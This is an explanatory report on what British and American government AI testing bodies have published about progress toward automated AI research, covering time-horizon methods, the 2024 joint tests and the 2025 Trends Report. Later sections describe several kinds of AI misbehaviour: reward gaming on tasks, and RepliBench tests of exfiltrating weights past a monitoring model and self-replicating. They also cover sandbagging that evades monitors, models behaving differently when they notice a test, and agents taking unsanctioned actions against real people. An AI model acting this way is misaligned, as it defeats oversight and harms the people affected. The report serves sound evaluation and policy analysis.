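# What government AI testing bodies have published about progress toward automated AI research

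## The testing bodies and how they measure a trend

Several governments run bodies that test the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These bodies give a model tasks in fields such as hacking, chemistry and software engineering, often before the developer releases it to the public (a pre-deployment test), and they publish some of their findings. Skill at AI research differs from the other abilities they test because a model that does an AI researcher's job could affect how soon models gain all the others. It therefore matters what these bodies publish about AI research and how far ahead they look.

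### The British and American institutes

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 (Say, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not include AI research. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister.

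The American body has had three names. President Biden established the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023, according to a copy of NBC News's *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its advisers that the center remained inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and FedScoop judged its main role more or less unchanged. By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches the wording of an executive order from President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports on the order's effects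 at the space agency NASA. The center's published evaluations carry the name CAISI.

It has become less clear whom the center answers to. Officially, it reports to the director of NIST, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. But in October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and says the center has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

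Both institutes depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. Developers work with the American center voluntarily, under agreements such as those described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The British institute (AISI) tests models before and after release and passes its findings to the companies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it did not want to impose requirements on them. A company that finds a test inconvenient can therefore make it harder to run, and one that keeps a strong model in-house doesn't have to show it to anyone. This limit matters more for AI research than for most subjects, because a company can use a model it never releases to build the next one.

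### What counts as automating AI research

AI research automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering work that improves AI systems. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses the phrase "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of such work. The institute and many others call it recursive self-improvement when the whole process runs with no human intervention, with AI systems building better successors, which build better successors in turn. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the same loop. The paper grew out of a workshop where experts disagreed about how far the loop could go.

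Ordinary coding help draws on the same skill as automated AI research but is not an example of it. When a programmer at a bank asks a chatbot for a function, the product is banking software, a person decides every step, and no AI system improves as a result. A researcher at an AI company who accepts suggestions for single lines of training code is closer to the boundary, because the work improves an AI system, but the researcher has delegated very little of it. The distinction depends on how much of the research the AI does, from choosing a question and designing an experiment to writing the code, running it and judging the result. AISI places current practice partway toward full automation. Agents (models that use tools to work through multi-step tasks) write and run code, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results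 to pursue.

A high score on a programming test is evidence about one part of automating AI research, but it doesn't show whether anyone has handed research over to AI systems or whether the research goes faster as a result.

### Three kinds of evidence

The simplest measure a tester can report is an agent's success rate on a fixed set of tasks, each attempted several times. The rate depends on the choice of tasks and on elicitation, the effort testers put into tools, prompts and computing budget to draw out a model's full ability. Success rates also become less useful over time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that models reach near-top scores on each new benchmark faster than on the last, and that scores on different benchmarks cannot be used to compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025.

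Kwa and West's solution was the time horizon, which converts AI systems' success rates into human working time. They developed it at METR, an independent non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. It has become the usual way to measure the trend.

Measured speed-up comes closest to the question of automated AI research, because it concerns the pace of research itself. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (one that further trains an existing model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it unlikely that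 the difference came from better participants. But the pilot covered only one task, and it compared two AI models, so the figure doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. Speed-up is even harder to measure inside a company, but according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has attempted it at Anthropic and put the acceleration at roughly a factor of two.

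A time horizon can't be converted directly into a speed-up. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors explained in a January note for METR (2026) that the conversion requires knowing how long a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand, for tasks of each length. A model with twice the horizon may need half as many interventions, but each failure may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

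### From human hours to a doubling time

The estimate starts from how long people take to complete tasks. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a multiple-choice question about which file is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds, to seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each and a few software tasks of up to 30 hours. The team paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

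Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the team scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, success meant reaching a human-level result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now also checks for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the work, and human reviewers make the final decision.

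Success falls as tasks get longer, and the third step is to draw a smooth curve through that decline. For each agent the team fitted

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *t* is the task's length in human time. The fit supplies the other two numbers: *β*, which sets how steeply success falls off, and *h*, which is the time horizon. To see why *h* marks the 50% point, set *t* equal to *h*. The bracket becomes zero, and σ(0) is one half.

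The curve gives a hypothetical agent with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.86 (using natural logarithms) a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, so nobody could safely rely on it for work of that length. Its chance is 77% on a half-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour one, and it reaches 80% at 24 minutes. This fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

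Estimating a doubling time requires several models, so the team plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon grows by a constant factor over equal periods. If the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by *b* per day, the horizon doubles every (ln 2)/*b* days. The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. This is a 3,300-fold rise, or between eleven and twelve doublings in a little over six years. The line through all the frontier models gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. UK AISI also reports doubling times, including one of eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

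The slope of such a line is more reliable than any single point on it. If the task set happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon is overestimated by a similar factor, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. The estimate for a single model can be very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

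The estimated slope also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR (2026) reported that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Fithian (2026) raises a deeper objection in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on the chart. Part of the fast climb through the 2-to-30-minute range may reflect the tasks more than improvement in the models.

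The professionals METR times are new to each task, as a new hire or a contractor would be. On a small set of real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and that the agents' results matched the contractors' times. By that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours could take an insider, such as an AI company's researcher working on the company's own code, as little as seven minutes.

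Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest update, covers longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Judging what is worth testing is a large part of research, so this result is more directly relevant to AI research automation than another doubling of the coding horizon would be.

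### How far a publication goes, and how worried it is

Anyone with a doubling time can project the trend forward, but small differences in the doubling time grow into larger differences in the projected date. Going from o3's horizon of 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings. Starting from April 2025, the horizon would reach a month in spring 2028 with a doubling time of 165 days, or in August 2027 with one of 131 days. Real forecasts have missed by more than the gap between those dates. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

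A testing body therefore has reason to choose carefully how far to go beyond its data, and its claims fall into four grades of caution. The most cautious is a *bare measurement*, which reports how a particular model did on particular tasks. Next is a *trend fitted to past data*, such as the 207-day doubling time, which describes growth only up to the latest model. Third is a *conditional warning*, which describes what could follow if the trend or the automation continued, without saying when. UK AISI gives one when it writes that faster AI progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities and assess risks. The least cautious is a *dated forecast*. Kwa and colleagues made one by placing the month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They called the extrapolation naive and hedged it well, but events can prove it wrong because it gives dates.

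Concern has its own scale, because a body can publish a steep trend without suggesting that governments should worry about it. The lowest grade, *on a test list*, means the body measures how well models do AI research, as it might measure any other capability. The next, *describes it as a risk*, means the body explains what might go wrong. The highest, *puts the matter to national leaders*, means the body tells them it calls for action. UK AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The grade covers only the automation of AI research, so alarm about AI-designed weapons, however strong, does not raise it.

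NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the focus of the American center's national-security evaluations. AI research is not among them. But NIST also assigns one of the center's teams to assess how AI capabilities may evolve and to write briefings and memos for government readers. The center's silence on AI research is hard to grade because the contents of those memos could fall anywhere on either scale.

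## The first joint US and UK model tests, 2024

The American center, now silent about AI research, worked on it in late 2024, when it was still US AISI. It joined its British counterpart in testing two new models on machine-learning work, and the president directed it in a memorandum to check whether models could build other, dangerous models. The companies have long since replaced the models, researchers have built harder tasks, and the White House has withdrawn the memorandum. But the 2024 episode put AI development on an American national-security list before anyone had published a trend that would have justified it.

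### Two tests before release

Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. The US and UK institutes had access to each model for a limited period before its release. They published a summary of the Sonnet test on 19 November, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and one of the o1 test on 18 December, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, each with a long technical report. Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned that the institutes had tested a version of the model but left out their results.

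In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave two reasons for testing AI development. AI systems were already helping developers filter data, run and debug experiments and tune training settings, so measuring that help would improve understanding of AI progress and its risks. The institutes also worried about indirect misuse, because a model that can't help with hacking might still help someone develop one that can. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) repeated both reasons almost word for word in their report on o1. These reasons are just enough for the grade *describes it as a risk*.

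### What the agents had to do

The two institutes ran separate tasks. US AISI took its tasks from a public benchmark introduced in *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024). Each task gives an agent a machine-learning problem, usually with some starter code, and asks for a better solution. In one, the agent trains a classifier to identify wildlife in undersea photographs. In others, it predicts house prices or classifies film reviews. In the only task about speed, the agent has to make a language model produce more text per second.

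Huang and Vora's benchmark has 13 tasks. US AISI dropped four because agents would have spent much of their time getting a first solution to run. For the remaining nine, it wrote fuller instructions and added scripts that let an agent check the format of its submission. These choices were sensible for a test with a limited budget, but they removed part of the job, since research engineers spend a good deal of their time getting a first version to run.

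Accuracy, error and speed have no common scale, so US AISI converted each result into a share of the distance between a baseline and the best known result:

$$s=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{m-m_0}{m^{*}-m_0}\right)\right)$$

Here *m* is the agent's result on data it has not seen, and *m₀* is the baseline, either the result of the starter code or of a simple guess. *m\** is the best human score on a public leaderboard. Where no leaderboard existed, US AISI used the highest value the metric allows, which may be harder to reach than any human record. If the starter classifier is right 60% of the time and the best human entry 90%, an agent that is right 75% of the time scores one half. An attempt that ended without a submission scored zero.

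The scale also stops at 1, so an agent that beat the best human entry would get the same score as one that equalled it. This didn't matter in 2024, when average scores were far below 1, but the test could not have tracked models' progress past human level.

In the Sonnet test, each model made five attempts at each task. Each attempt was limited to 60 messages, and most finished within four hours. For o1, US AISI raised the number of attempts to ten and the message limit to 100, but capped the running time of the agent's tools at two hours. In both tests, the agent could not submit until it had used part of its allowance, which discouraged it from stopping at the first solution that worked.

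### The scores

| Model | Sonnet test, average | o1 test, average | o1 test, best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | not tested | 47.7% | 81.0% |
| o1-preview | not tested | 48.7% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 57.3% | 48.6% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | 46.2% | 30.0% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.5% | 23.6% | 55.9% |

The averages have standard errors of about 4 to 7 percentage points. US AISI found no statistically significant improvement from the original Sonnet to the upgraded one, and it judged o1 similar to the best of the older models.

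The published figures contain some inconsistencies. The summary of the Sonnet test gives the best older model's score as 48%, but the detailed table gives 46.2%. GPT-4o's nine listed task scores average 34%, not the 22.5% shown beneath them, though GPT-4o comes last either way. The o1 report describes nine tasks but gives scores for only eight, omitting the house prices task.

A bigger problem is that the original Sonnet scored lower in the second test than in the first, although nobody had altered the model. On the eight tasks that appear in both tables, its average fell from 44% to 30%. That 14-point drop is larger than the upgraded Sonnet's 11-point gain in the first test. A likely cause is elicitation, since US AISI and UK AISI had tuned the agents to the two Sonnet models for the first test and then adapted them to o1 for the second. Chance and the two-hour cap on tools may also have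 contributed.

The last column of the table probably best reflects how a developer would use such an agent. Machine-learning results are easy to check, so a developer can run ten attempts and keep the best one. On that measure, o1 rises from 48% to 81% and ranks first. US AISI also considered this figure more realistic, but noted that using the test data to pick the best attempt slightly inflates the score.

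### The British tasks and the limits of both suites

UK AISI used 14 groups of tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR's. The tasks would take an expert between five minutes and 20 hours. Two groups dealt with machine learning. In one, the agent had to find the bugs in a training run that was going much worse than expected, which takes an expert one to two hours. In the other, it had to write an efficient program to remove duplicates from a large dataset, which takes an expert six hours. An attempt counted as a success only if it scored above 80%.

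The models rarely succeeded at debugging or removing duplicates. In the test of the upgraded Sonnet, that model succeeded in two of 20 debugging attempts and none of ten attempts at removing duplicates, and UK AISI reported the average of the two rates as 5%. The original Sonnet and GPT-4o failed every attempt. In the later o1 test, o1 and the upgraded Sonnet each succeeded in one of 20 debugging attempts and again never succeeded at removing duplicates, and UK AISI reported the average as 2%. The models did far better at ordinary software engineering, where the upgraded Sonnet succeeded 66% of the time in the earlier test and o1 succeeded 50% of the time in the later one.

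The same model scored 57% on the US machine-learning tasks and 5% on the UK ones. The US scale gave credit for any improvement over the baseline, while the UK scale gave credit only above a high threshold. NIST's summaries included the 57% but not the 5%, although they did include the UK scores for software engineering and general reasoning.

UK AISI's staff also read some of the attempts. On the duplicates task, the upgraded Sonnet tried a wider range of solutions than the other models, but it never tested its program on a sample of the data or measured which parts were slow. It tended to go straight for a solution that might work instead of running experiments to learn more about the problem. This is more informative about AI research automation than the percentages are, since research consists largely of finding things out before settling on an approach.

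The institutes called the findings preliminary and warned that the comparisons could not reliably rank the models. They had spent far less on each task than a person's time would have cost, so the scores might understate what the models could do. The version of o1 they received also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and a better-adjusted version might have scored higher. UK AISI added that it might have counted some technical faults in the Sonnet test as failures by the agent, and that models may have already seen the answers to public tasks. US AISI wanted more realistic tasks than its "relatively narrow range of self-contained machine learning challenges".

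### No trend, and harder tests since

Neither report drew a trend from these scores, so both are *bare measurements*. US AISI would probably have struggled to draw one. The five models in the o1 test, released over about six months, averaged 30%, 24%, 49%, 49% and 48% in order of release. Adding the scores from the Sonnet test would have made a trend even harder to draw, because the unchanged models' scores differed so much between the two tests.

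UK AISI was closer to having data it could plot. It had an estimate of human working time for every group of tasks, and METR had timed people on many of the tasks. In 2024, UK AISI used these times only to separate tasks of less than an hour from longer ones. Kwa and colleagues used the same kind of data in 2025 to develop the time horizon measure.

Results on harder benchmarks suggest that the American tasks, which included improving a standard classifier, were modest and far from research. *MLE-bench* uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. Its best agent, running on o1-preview, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven competitions on open research problems that call for new methods. Like US AISI, it scores agents on a scale from a baseline to the top human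 result. The best agent tested, an experimental Gemini model from December 2024, closed 9.3% of that gap.

UK AISI moved on to simplified AI research tasks in 2025. Anthropic now applies its own threshold for automated AI research and development. Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross this threshold, because it was weaker than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Outside testers still depend on an invitation, and Ticong (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

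### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, two days after the upgraded Sonnet came out, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). It made US AISI the government's main point of contact for voluntary testing and gave the institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies cooperated. A summary by the law firm Covington, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), links this to the testing agreements US AISI had announced with two American AI companies that August.

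The memorandum required the tests to assess whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behavior on its own, or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". The tests also had to cover any other risk the institute might identify.

The words "such capabilities" refer to the harmful abilities listed just before. Read literally, the clause is about dangerous models spreading. A model safe enough to release could still let somebody build one that was not. The clause does not cover whether AI would speed up AI research in general, much less recursive self-improvement.

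Other passages support this reading. The memorandum attributes recent AI progress to better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger datasets, and does not list AI doing the research as a cause. It also tells US AISI to write guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities, naming biological and chemical weapons and automated hacking but not AI development. A broader reading is possible, because an agent able to build one general-purpose model could presumably build a harmful one too, and the item on other risks let the institute examine any other risk it chose. Still, the memorandum expresses concern about what someone might build and shows no sign of concern about how fast they might build it.

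The institutes tested Sonnet before Anthropic released it, and the memorandum did not yet exist, so the clause did not prompt the test. But the institutes' example of a model that helps someone develop a hacking model is so close to the clause that both probably came from the same thinking. Neither test addressed the clause directly, because no agent had to build a model that could do harm. The agents trained classifiers on film reviews and sea creatures, so the tests measured a general skill that building a harmful model would require.

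In a line-by-line commentary from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers welcomed a separate instruction to develop benchmarks for general abilities. He noted that models still struggled to stay on track during long tasks, and thought that fixing this could transform hacking, weapons-related experiments and military research. He did not mention AI research, although staying on track during long tasks is similar to the ability that the time-horizon metric would soon measure.

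### What became of it

Another commentator, Vivek Chilukuri, warned that any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on the next administration. On that day President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, under which Biden had issued the memorandum. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gave the national security advisor 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind, though it did not name NSM-25. The deadline for testing two models fell in April 2025. US AISI's first yearly report to the president on its findings was due in July, after the institute had become CAISI.

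NSM-25 ended on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" it, which implies that it had stayed in force until then, at least on paper. Under the new memorandum, the military and the intelligence agencies must adopt AI faster and make sure their systems are reliable and controllable. Its public text doesn't list dangerous capabilities to test for or mention AI systems developing other AI systems, but it provides for a classified annex, which could do either. A separate executive order from the same week set up a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models' cyber capabilities, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

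The early listing shows that officials took the capability seriously without evidence of a trend, because it would be dangerous if it arrived. That is a sound reason to start testing early. But adding an item to a test list takes little effort, so the listing is weak evidence that anyone in government expected automated AI research soon. The practical benefit of starting early would have been a baseline for measuring later models. The institutes did not get one, because US AISI changed its set-up between the two tests and its scores for unchanged models moved by more than the differences it was trying to detect. By the time others had published a trend, the American list that might have made use of it was being phased out.

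## The UK Frontier AI Trends Report, December 2025

On 18 December 2025, a year after the joint results on o1, UK AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of how frontier models had changed over two years of testing. Until then, the institute had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report has detailed figures on hacking, biology, chemistry, software and self-replication (a model copying itself onto other computers), but only one line on one chart for AI research.

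### Two years of tests in one set of charts

AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. The Trends Report concentrates on models released between 2022 and October 2025, so AISI must have tested some models that were released before the institute existed. AISI ran each model ten times on each task unless a caption states otherwise. Many of the charts plot the best result so far, so the line rises only when a new model beats every earlier one. These charts represent the frontier fairly but don't show how typical models performed.

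AISI didn't name models or companies in its results because it wanted to show broad trends, not rank developers. It also withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which makes sense for a task about recovering a virus. But without these names and details, outsiders can't check whether one developer's models produced most of a jump in performance, or whether a task resembles something the models saw in training.

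AISI dates each model on its charts by first release, even where it tested a later version. Developers usually improve a model after release, so some models from before 2025 probably score higher on the charts than they would have at release. AISI acknowledged that it may understate the pace of improvement for this reason.

For the error bars, AISI worked out each model's success rate on each task and then calculated the standard error of the average:

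$$\text{SEM}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks, and *n* is the number of tasks. Suppose a model always succeeds on seven of 11 tasks and always fails on the other four. Its average is 64%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points. Running each task a thousand times would not reduce that error; only adding tasks would. The formula also treats tasks as independent, so it understates the error if several draw on the same skill. These limits don't cast doubt on the large rises in the Trends Report, but small gaps between models mean little, as AISI warned.

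### Software tasks of an hour or more

The report's clearest result on autonomy is for software tasks. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time at tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded 42% of the time, according to the figure beside AISI's chart. Success at tasks that take between 15 seconds and an hour had also risen a great deal since 2022.

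The 42% score in the top band can't be read as a time horizon of about an hour, because the band has no upper limit. The tasks AISI used in the joint tests of 2024 ran up to 20 hours. The score would be much more impressive if many of the tasks in the band take a day than if most take 70 minutes, but AISI did not publish the distribution of task lengths. The durations are also experts' estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. AISI reported a doubling time only for its cyber tasks, at roughly eight months. For other fields, it cited METR's finding that task lengths were growing there as well.

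AISI described the software tasks as "well-scoped", meaning that each task specifies what the agent has to deliver. Automatic grading more or less requires this, but it means the tasks don't test whether the agent can choose what to deliver.

### A line without a number

The executive summary ends with three charts of capability, one each for biology and chemistry, cyber, and autonomy. The autonomy chart divides AISI's tasks into three groups:

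- *Basic precursor skills* are abilities that an agent would need before it could do anything hazardous on its own.
- *Simplified AI R&D* covers cut-down versions of AI research work. The risk AISI attached to this group was "AI dramatically increasing the rate of AI development".
- *Simplified self-replication* covers cut-down versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself across computers.

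AISI measured AI research and plotted the result over time, but it gave no values beside the line or in the text. The caption refers readers to the chapter on loss of control for more about the autonomy tasks, but that chapter covers only self-replication and sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms in a test. AISI did not describe any AI research task, explain how it scored one or compare the agents with people.

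This is less than AISI published in the joint reports of 2024, where it described its two machine-learning tasks and gave the number of successes on each. It is unclear whether those tasks belong to the newer group, so nobody outside AISI can connect the two sets of results.

The summary's headline for autonomy is the rise in success on software tasks from under 5% to over 40%. The chart with the AI research line appears under the same heading, so a hurried reader could mistake the 40% for the AI research score. The figure is for software tasks from the autonomy suite, and AISI did not explain how those tasks overlap with the three groups.

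The contrast with the other subjects is stark:

| Subject | What AISI published | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Two sets of more than 280 questions, plus tests of lab protocols, troubleshooting and DNA design | PhD-level experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry |
| Cyber | Success at four levels of difficulty, task length over time, attacks on a simulated network | Levels defined by years of professional experience |
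| Software | Success in three bands of task length | Experts' estimates of working time |
| Self-replication | A trend over 11 evaluations, top scores at four stages | None |
| AI research | One line on a summary chart, no printed value | None |

In biology, AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI published no equivalent trial for AI research, such as one testing whether engineers with AI finish experiments sooner. It planned to start measuring AI's effect on the pace of scientific research, including how well models generate hypotheses and predict the outcomes of experiments, but announced this in the chapter on chemistry and biology.

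Despite the gap, AISI has shown interest in automated AI research. In 2024 it paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about the automation of their own work and how to test for it. AISI's website lists AI systems "conducting their own AI research" first among its questions about autonomy. But the topic isn't one of the six risk domains in AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, which are cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It would fall under autonomous systems, where the team's stated focus was whether models could get around the controls placed on them, with self-replication as the worked example.

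The Trends Report therefore rates only *on a test list* on the scale of concern. AISI's caption names faster AI development as a risk, but AISI did not explain what might go wrong if it happened. The joint reports of 2024 went a little further by giving reasons for testing. For looking ahead, the Trends Report's unlabeled line about past models counts as a *bare measurement* with little detail.

### Self-replication and RepliBench

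AISI's chapter on loss of control covers self-replication instead of automated AI research. A self-replicating model makes copies of itself, whereas automated AI research aims to produce a better model. An agent could be excellent at renting servers but bad at training a successor. Both require some of the same practical skills, such as getting computing power and setting up a model to run on it, so progress in one is weak evidence about the other.

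AISI tests self-replication with its own benchmark, RepliBench. According to its research agenda, AISI builds such tests by repeatedly breaking a dangerous ability down into the smaller abilities it depends on, until each is small enough to test. It then sets up imitation websites, programming interfaces and networks in which an agent can attempt each one. In one evaluation, the agent must copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while completing a legitimate task, without a second AI model noticing. Others involve passing the identity checks that financial services require, or buying computing power from a cloud provider.

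AISI based its trend on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. AISI did not explain why it chose those 11, though an unrepresentative choice alone could hardly produce a rise that large.

According to AISI, the top scores by stage in the third quarter of 2025 were 80% for obtaining a model's weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for replicating onto it and 70% for staying there. AISI concluded that models do best at the early steps and struggle with the later ones. The 46% score fits this conclusion better than the 70% score does, although only one of the five models scored that high.

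A real attempt would need all the steps in sequence. If one model had all four top scores, and success at one step made no difference to the next, its chance of getting through would be

$$0.80\times0.84\times0.46\times0.70\approx0.22$$

or roughly one in five. That is a rough illustration, since a model good at one step is probably good at the others too. It also applies only to simplified steps, with nobody trying to shut the agent down. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and AISI added that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to unprompted.

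AISI reported no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to self-replicate or sandbag. To check for sandbagging, it ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, though in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. It described no similar search for self-replication. RepliBench measures whether models can copy themselves, not whether they would try to unprompted, and a model given other work in a test may have had no reason to try. The finding also offers less reassurance about spontaneous behavior in general since AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), which describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge.

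### Too low and too high at once

In the appendix, AISI warned that it may be underestimating the most that models can do. It often couldn't fine-tune the models, didn't give them as much computing power per attempt as they could use, and didn't always build tools suited to the task. The Trends Report contains some evidence of how much these limits on elicitation matter. Two weeks of work on the tools and instructions for one model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best set-up also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing power that an unoptimized one needed. On SWE-bench, a public software benchmark, the best outside tools raised average success by almost 40% over a basic set-up in late 2024. The gap had narrowed by the most recent tests, but AISI couldn't tell whether this was a real change or a result of models nearing the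 benchmark's maximum score.

Weak elicitation can distort the trend as well as lower individual scores. In mid-2026, AISI found that raising the cap on computing power changed both how hard a task the agents could solve and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. If newer models make better use of a lot of computing power than older ones do, a fixed cap understates their ability by more each year and makes progress look slower than it is.

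Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could also lower scores. Models can sandbag when a tester tells them to, sometimes subtly enough to evade automated monitors. AISI tried to detect it with monitors that check a model's output and probes that measure its internal activity. The probes worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate when AISI tested a larger model on a more complex task with outside tools. AI research tasks are usually complex and involve tools, so they are among the tests where sandbagging would be hardest to detect.

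AISI's tasks were simplified, and it cautioned that success in controlled tests may not carry over to real work, where delay, cost and fitting in with existing systems all matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that software benchmarks may similarly overstate progress because they leave out limited resources, incomplete information and coordination between several agents.

In AISI's simplified tasks, the agent gets a question, some data and a way of scoring the answer. A researcher at an AI company has to choose the question, argue for a share of scarce computing power and sometimes wait weeks to learn whether an idea that worked on a small model also works on a large one. An agent could do very well on the simplified tasks without being able to do any of this.

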